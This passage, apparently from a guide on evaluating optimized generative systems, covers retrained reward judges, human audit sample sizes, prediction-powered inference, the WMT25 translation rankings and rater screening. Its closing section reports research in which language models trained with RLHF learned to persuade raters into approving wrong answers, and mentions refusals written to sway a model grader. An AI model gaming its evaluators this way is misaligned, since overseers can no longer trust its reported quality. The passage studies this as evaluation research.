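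This is evidence that the loop reduces the judge's faults rather than just replacing them with new ones, at least over four rounds. But the judges were converging on the gold judge, and the loop can't correct the gold judge's own errors. If human raters took its place, the loop would miss whatever they overlook.

Some developers retrain the judge without ratings, teaching it to tell generated images from better ones. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore. Whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image, the researchers retrained part of PickScore to prefer the references. The resulting generator scored 22.78 on PickScore, nearly the same as the 22.82 from training on a fixed judge, but expert raters preferred its image quality in 70 percent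 of comparisons.

The fault shrank but did not disappear. Raters found the new pictures more attractive than the untrained generator's, but the new pictures still had worse image quality, which Mao and colleagues attribute to a remaining bias in PickScore. They got better results when they replaced PickScore with a judge that was built on DINOv2 features and also retrained during the process. *AdaGen* (2026) describes a similar method, adopted after a fixed reward model led to pictures that resembled one another in style.

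A judge retrained like this learns to reward resemblance to the references, which is only as good a goal as the references are. When Mao and colleagues used the same method with anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime. The training loop also resembles a GAN's, and GANs still produce texture that looks plausible but is wrong.

### Why scores from successive judges don't compare

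If a system averages 3.0 under the first judge and its successor averages 2.5 under the second, quality hasn't necessarily fallen. A reward model learns only differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. Wolf and colleagues gave each new judge a randomly initialised output layer, so nothing tied its zero point to the previous judge's. The size of the differences can also change, because a judge trained on less consistent labels learns to make less extreme predictions. Quality metrics with a fixed scale have a similar problem. When Netflix capped VMAF's enhancement gain, the score of one unchanged test frame dropped by 65 points.

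Wolf and colleagues standardised the scores before comparing judges. If two judges score the same outputs, subtracting each judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts their scores on a common scale, but both judges remain biased. The second judge was retrained to penalise the old system's faults, and the new system learned to score well on that judge, so it will tend to favour the new system even if one fault has merely replaced another. The first judge has the opposite bias, since the old system learned to exploit it. A fixed set of outputs with human ratings can show whether a new judge has become worse at catching old faults, but it contains no examples of the new system's faults.

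## What can human audits establish, and how many ratings do they need?

An audit needs outputs from the optimized system, because ratings collected before that system existed can't show its faults. In the earlier example of trick outputs, a validation set of 500 random outputs would probably contain no tricks, but tricks make up 63 percent of what the system releases when it picks the best of 1,000. Someone who reads five released outputs has a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one trick. The old validation may have been accurate for the random outputs it covered, but the system now releases selected ones.

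What an audit can establish depends on the comparison. Comparing the system's outputs with those from before optimization shows whether quality rose or fell. Comparing them with real photographs or professional translations shows whether the outputs have faults that a saturated score misses. To measure how much the judge's scores are inflated, people have to rate outputs on a scale that the developer can match to the judge's, because a preference between two versions doesn't show how much better one is.

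### The arithmetic of a paired comparison

In a blind paired comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the better one. If optimization changed nothing that people care about, each version should win about half the time. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons that the new version would win in the long run. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the audit needs about

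$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, called the power, at 80 percent. A true preference of 60 percent takes about 190 comparisons, 55 percent takes about 780, and 52 percent takes about 4,900.

Small audits can miss sizeable differences. In the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, an outside model preferred one side in 42 of 80 cases. Eighty comparisons can reliably detect only a preference of about 65 percent or more, so this result does not rule out a sizeable difference. Even with 780 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval extends 3.5 percentage points on each side of the estimate. A developer who wants to claim that quality has not fallen should decide beforehand how large a fall would matter and check that the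 interval excludes a fall of that size.

The number of votes an audit needs also depends on whether the votes are independent. If $m$ people judge each pair and their votes correlate at $\rho$, the audit needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many votes as it would with independent votes. With five votes per pair and a correlation of 0.3, detecting a 55 percent preference takes about 1,720 votes on 344 pairs, compared with 780 votes on 780 different pairs. New prompts are usually a better use of money than extra votes on old ones. Votes are also correlated if one person casts them all, because that person's tastes affect every comparison.

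A preference share also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A chatbot could win 55 percent of comparisons through slightly nicer wording while giving dangerous advice in 1 percent of its answers. Finding rare faults is a separate task. If raters find no case of a fault in 300 random outputs, they can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 outputs with no faults.

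### Choosing which outputs to rate

Outputs on which judges disagree are a good place to look for faults, since at least one judge must be wrong. The maximum differentiation method constructs such disagreements. But a sample chosen this way doesn't represent the system's usual outputs, so the unweighted average of its ratings is biased.

Suppose a system has produced 10,000 outputs, and the judges disagree on 1,000 of them. People would find a fault in 40 percent of those and in 5 percent of the rest, so the overall rate is 8.5 percent. If an auditor rates 250 outputs from each group, the raw fault rate is 22.5 percent. To correct it, the auditor divides each result $y_i$ (1 for a fault, 0 otherwise) by the probability $\pi_i$ of having chosen that output:

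$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{rated}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each rated output then represents 4 outputs in the first group and 36 in the second, and the expected estimate is again 8.5 percent. The next table compares three ways to allocate 500 ratings and gives the standard error of the reweighted fault rate in percentage points.

| Ratings where judges disagree | Ratings where judges agree | Faults found | Standard error |
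|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 (random sample) | About 450 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 400 | 60 | 1.10 |
| 250 | 250 | 113 | 1.28 |

Splitting the ratings equally finds far more faults to study, but it estimates the average slightly less accurately than a plain random sample. Estimates of the average are most accurate when disagreements make up only about twice their natural share of the sample. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to focus on finding faults or measuring how common they are.

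Disagreement among the judges also can't reveal a fault they all miss, so some of the human ratings have to go to outputs on which the judges agree, particularly those they all score highly.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large contest chose the texts that people rated. The organizers used a model to predict which documents would be hard to translate, and kept the hardest ones in three of the subject areas. People then rated only the half of the test material on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This is sensible for ranking systems, because near-identical translations can't separate them, but the scores describe hard texts rather than typical ones. Literary texts got the highest scores, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the contest had too few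 stories to select the hard ones.

### Combining ratings with judge scores

Judge scores cost almost nothing, while human ratings are expensive. Prediction-powered inference uses many of the first and a few of the second. Let $f(x)$ be the judge's score for output $x$ and $y$ the human rating. The judge scores $N$ outputs $\tilde x_j$, and people rate another $n$ outputs $x_i$ from the same system. The estimate of average quality is

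$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f(x_i)\right).$$

The first term is the judge's average score. The second term, the correction, is the average difference between the human ratings and the judge's scores for the same outputs. It removes the judge's bias on average, however large, as long as the rated outputs are a random sample (or reweighted as above) and nobody has trained the judge on those ratings.

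For example, suppose the judge gives 10,000 outputs an average of 7.8 out of 10. On 200 other outputs, its average is 7.7 and the human average is 6.5. The correction is −1.2, so the estimate is 6.6. Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{y-f}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and $\sigma_{y-f}$ that of the differences. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.0, the judge's scores 1.8 and the differences 1.0, the standard error is 0.07, compared with 0.14 for the 200 ratings alone. It would take about 750 ratings without the judge to get the same precision.

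The correction holds only for the system that produced the rated outputs. Suppose that before optimization the judge's average was 6.4 and the human average was 6.2, a correction of −0.2. A developer who applied that correction to the new score of 7.8 would report a quality of 7.6 and a gain of 1.4 points, when the real gain is about 0.4. Optimization favours outputs that the judge overrates, so the correction is the part of the estimate most likely to change, and it needs new human ratings after every round.

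Optimization can also destroy the saving. In the example, the judge's scores and the human ratings correlate at 0.87. If the correlation on the new outputs fell to 0.3, with the same standard deviations, the standard error would be 0.16, worse than using the ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(\tilde x_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x_i)\right).$$

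Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the original estimate. They choose the weight from the data, and find that the result is essentially never worse than either. For an average, the best weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

With this weight and a large $N$, the number of ratings needed falls by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between ratings and scores. A correlation of 0.87 saves three quarters of the ratings, but 0.3 saves only 9 percent. Prediction-powered inference therefore saves far fewer ratings once optimization has made the judge uninformative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning sample sizes, but the developer still has to guess what the correlation will be after optimization, and ratings from an earlier round will tend to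 make that guess too high.

### Two rankings of the same translation systems

The 2025 WMT contest shows how much a human audit can change a ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, first ranked the entries automatically. For most language pairs, their "AutoRank" puts the scores of five judges on a common scale and averages them. Three judges are the learned metrics CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, and two are language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, that grade translations without a reference. The organizers warned that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and said that human ratings would replace it. They had mixed different kinds of judge to reduce this bias, but acknowledged that the learned metrics' scores are highly correlated and that some entrants had used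 the language-model grading method as a reward.

For 14 of the 16 language pairs in the human evaluation, raters marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, professional translators classified each error, and a formula computed the score.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion weights, had the most conspicuous change in rank. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a larger version of xCOMET and the language model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank put it first in 15 of the 16 language pairs. By human score, it came first among the systems in only one of those 15, English to Korean, and its median place was fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that the organizers prompted to translate, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

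The table shows some of the larger changes for English to Japanese, among the 18 systems that people rated.

| System | Place by AutoRank | Place by human score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | 79.9 |
| In2x | 2 | 12 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 85.8 |
| KIKIS | 6 | 13 (tied) | 76.2 |
| Algharb | 7 | 2 | 85.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 10 | 3 | 84.8 |

In2x chose among candidate translations by minimum Bayes risk decoding, and KIKIS used a language model that reasons before ranking them. Both placed much lower in the human ranking than in AutoRank. Algharb also selected its translations with metrics but placed higher with human raters, so selecting with a metric doesn't always lead to a drop. A high AutoRank also sometimes reflected real quality. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in 10 language pairs among those with public weights and at most 20 billion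 parameters. Kocmi and colleagues say only that its training rewards may explain the difference between its two rankings. Their caution is justified because the systems differ in many other ways.

The judges' separate scores support the explanation that training on one version of xCOMET inflated the scores of related metrics. For English to Czech, all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both language-model judges put Gemini slightly ahead, as the human raters later did. The same split occurred for English to Egyptian Arabic. In both cases, the learned metrics determined the average.

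Egyptian Arabic also shows that automatic metrics can fail without optimization. Human raters gave AutoRank's top three systems scores between 1.4 and 3.2 out of 100, but gave 77.0 to GPT-4.1, which AutoRank placed well below them. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that metrics of this kind usually get no information about which language the translation should be in.

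The organizers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, about 18 per language pair. The rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system with an inflated score could therefore take a better system's place in the audit. For its next contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every entry except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking.

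For English to Japanese, 40 raters made 7,182 annotations, 378 for each system. Each annotation took 89 seconds on average, so auditing this one language pair took about 178 hours of work. The annotations were enough to distinguish a score of 85.8 from one of 84.4, partly because every system had translated the same passages.

### Noisy, careless and hostile raters

Raters often disagree. When Kocmi and colleagues gave every rater in a language pair the same set of passages, the average correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, with Japanese at 0.28. Part of this variation comes from the translations, because raters agree more easily when some translations are nearly worthless and others are good.

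Averaging reduces this noise. If two raters' scores correlate at $r$, the averages of two separate groups of $k$ raters should correlate at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.28$, groups of ten would reach about 0.80. Auditors need groups of this size to judge individual outputs, but they do better to spread the same number of ratings over more outputs if they are only comparing two systems' averages.

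Careless raters mostly weaken the measured preference. If a fifth of the answers in a paired comparison are random clicks, a true preference of 55 percent looks like 54 percent, and the audit needs about 1,220 comparisons instead of 780. But averaging doesn't correct a mistake that raters share. In machine translation, for example, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared WMT's own ratings with errors marked by professional translators. WMT's ratings came from crowd workers for one language pair and from a mix of researchers and translators for another. The two sets of judgments correlated poorly, and the professionals found a much larger gap between human and machine translations.

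Hostile raters are worse, because they push scores in a chosen direction. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Saupe, 2025) tested whether standard screening methods catch them. Saupe simulated 30 honest raters of 20 images, based on the ratings in KonIQ-10k, and added five hostile ones. For each screening method, a search algorithm tried 45,000 sets of hostile ratings to find the set that distorted the results most. Saupe repeated this search on 250 simulated datasets. The table gives the average error in the mean opinion scores, on a five-point scale.

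| Screening method | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| Entropy-based, told that there are five attackers | 0.206 |
| Mean distance from other raters | 0.212 |
| None | 0.372 |
| ITU, based on counts of extreme ratings | 0.373 |
| ITU, based on correlation | 0.432 |
| ITU, repeated removal of the least correlated rater | 1.582 |

Without any attack, the error was 0.115. None of the three screening methods from ITU standards did better than no screening. The first caught none of the attackers. The last removed 93 percent of the honest raters, because their correlation with the average is often below the required 0.75. A lower threshold might help.

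A much simpler method, which removes anyone whose ratings are on average more than one standard deviation from the image's mean (a z-score distance above 1), nearly halved the damage. In a second test with continuous ratings, SUREAL, a sophisticated weighting method included in two ITU standards, gave the five attackers 98 percent of the total weight.

These attackers were unrealistically capable, since they knew the true quality of every image and could test their ratings against the screening method thousands of times. A private audit with paid raters probably won't face attackers like these. But if ratings aren't screened, five raters out of 35 who simply choose the wrong extreme every time can move a score by more than a third of a point, which could easily decide a contest between similar systems.

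### Faults that raters miss

Honest, trained raters overlook things too. A translation researcher examined the official annotations for the English-to-Serbian part of WMT25 and found that raters had left words that don't exist in Serbian unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors. Some raters had marked every word as wrong only because the translation used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90.

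The researcher then re-annotated 40 documents for nine of the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average barely changed, from 89.3 to 87.4, but Claude 4's fell from 85.9 to 63.2 and an online translation service's from 84.0 to 70.7. GPT-4.1 dropped from first place to fourth. The new scores are one person's opinion, so they don't prove that the official scores were wrong, but differences of 20 points are far larger than the sampling error that audits usually report.

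The new annotation also credited passages that sounded especially natural. These made up 5.7 percent of the words in GemTrans's output, a larger share than in any other translation, including the human one, though GemTrans also made many grammatical errors. Raters who only mark errors can't credit such passages, so optimizing for their ratings might well produce translations that are correct but dull.

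### When the system learns to persuade its raters

A system can also learn to exploit its raters' mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. People judged whether the models' answers were correct. Training made people more likely to approve the answers, but did not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

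The raters also made more mistakes. On a question-answering task, their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent with a reward designed for the task, and from 40.8 to 48.2 percent with a general one. On programming tasks, it rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. In particular, they accepted many more wrong answers, often with complete confidence. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that errors in the original reward had encouraged persuasion.

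Liu and colleagues later found something similar with model judges when they discovered refusals written to persuade a grader. These were easy to recognise once someone read them, but a subtle error in a long program is much harder to notice.

A simple calculation shows why approval can't settle the matter. Suppose raters approve a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones, and a share $q$ of all answers is correct. Their overall approval is then

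$$a = tq + w(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{a-w}{t-w}.$$

If half the answers are correct, with $t = 0.8$ and $w = 0.4$, approval is 60 percent. If training leaves accuracy unchanged but raises $w$ to 0.6 by making the wrong answers more convincing, approval rises to 70 percent. With thousands of ratings, this increase would be highly statistically significant, and a developer would mistake it for progress.

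The second formula recovers the true accuracy only if the developer knows $t$ and $w$ for the newly trained system. Measuring them requires a sample of questions whose answers can be checked, for example by running programs against thorough tests or by giving experts enough time and the right sources. As with the correction in prediction-powered inference, the developer can't reuse old values, because training may have changed them. If nobody can check any of the answers, collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of approval more precise.
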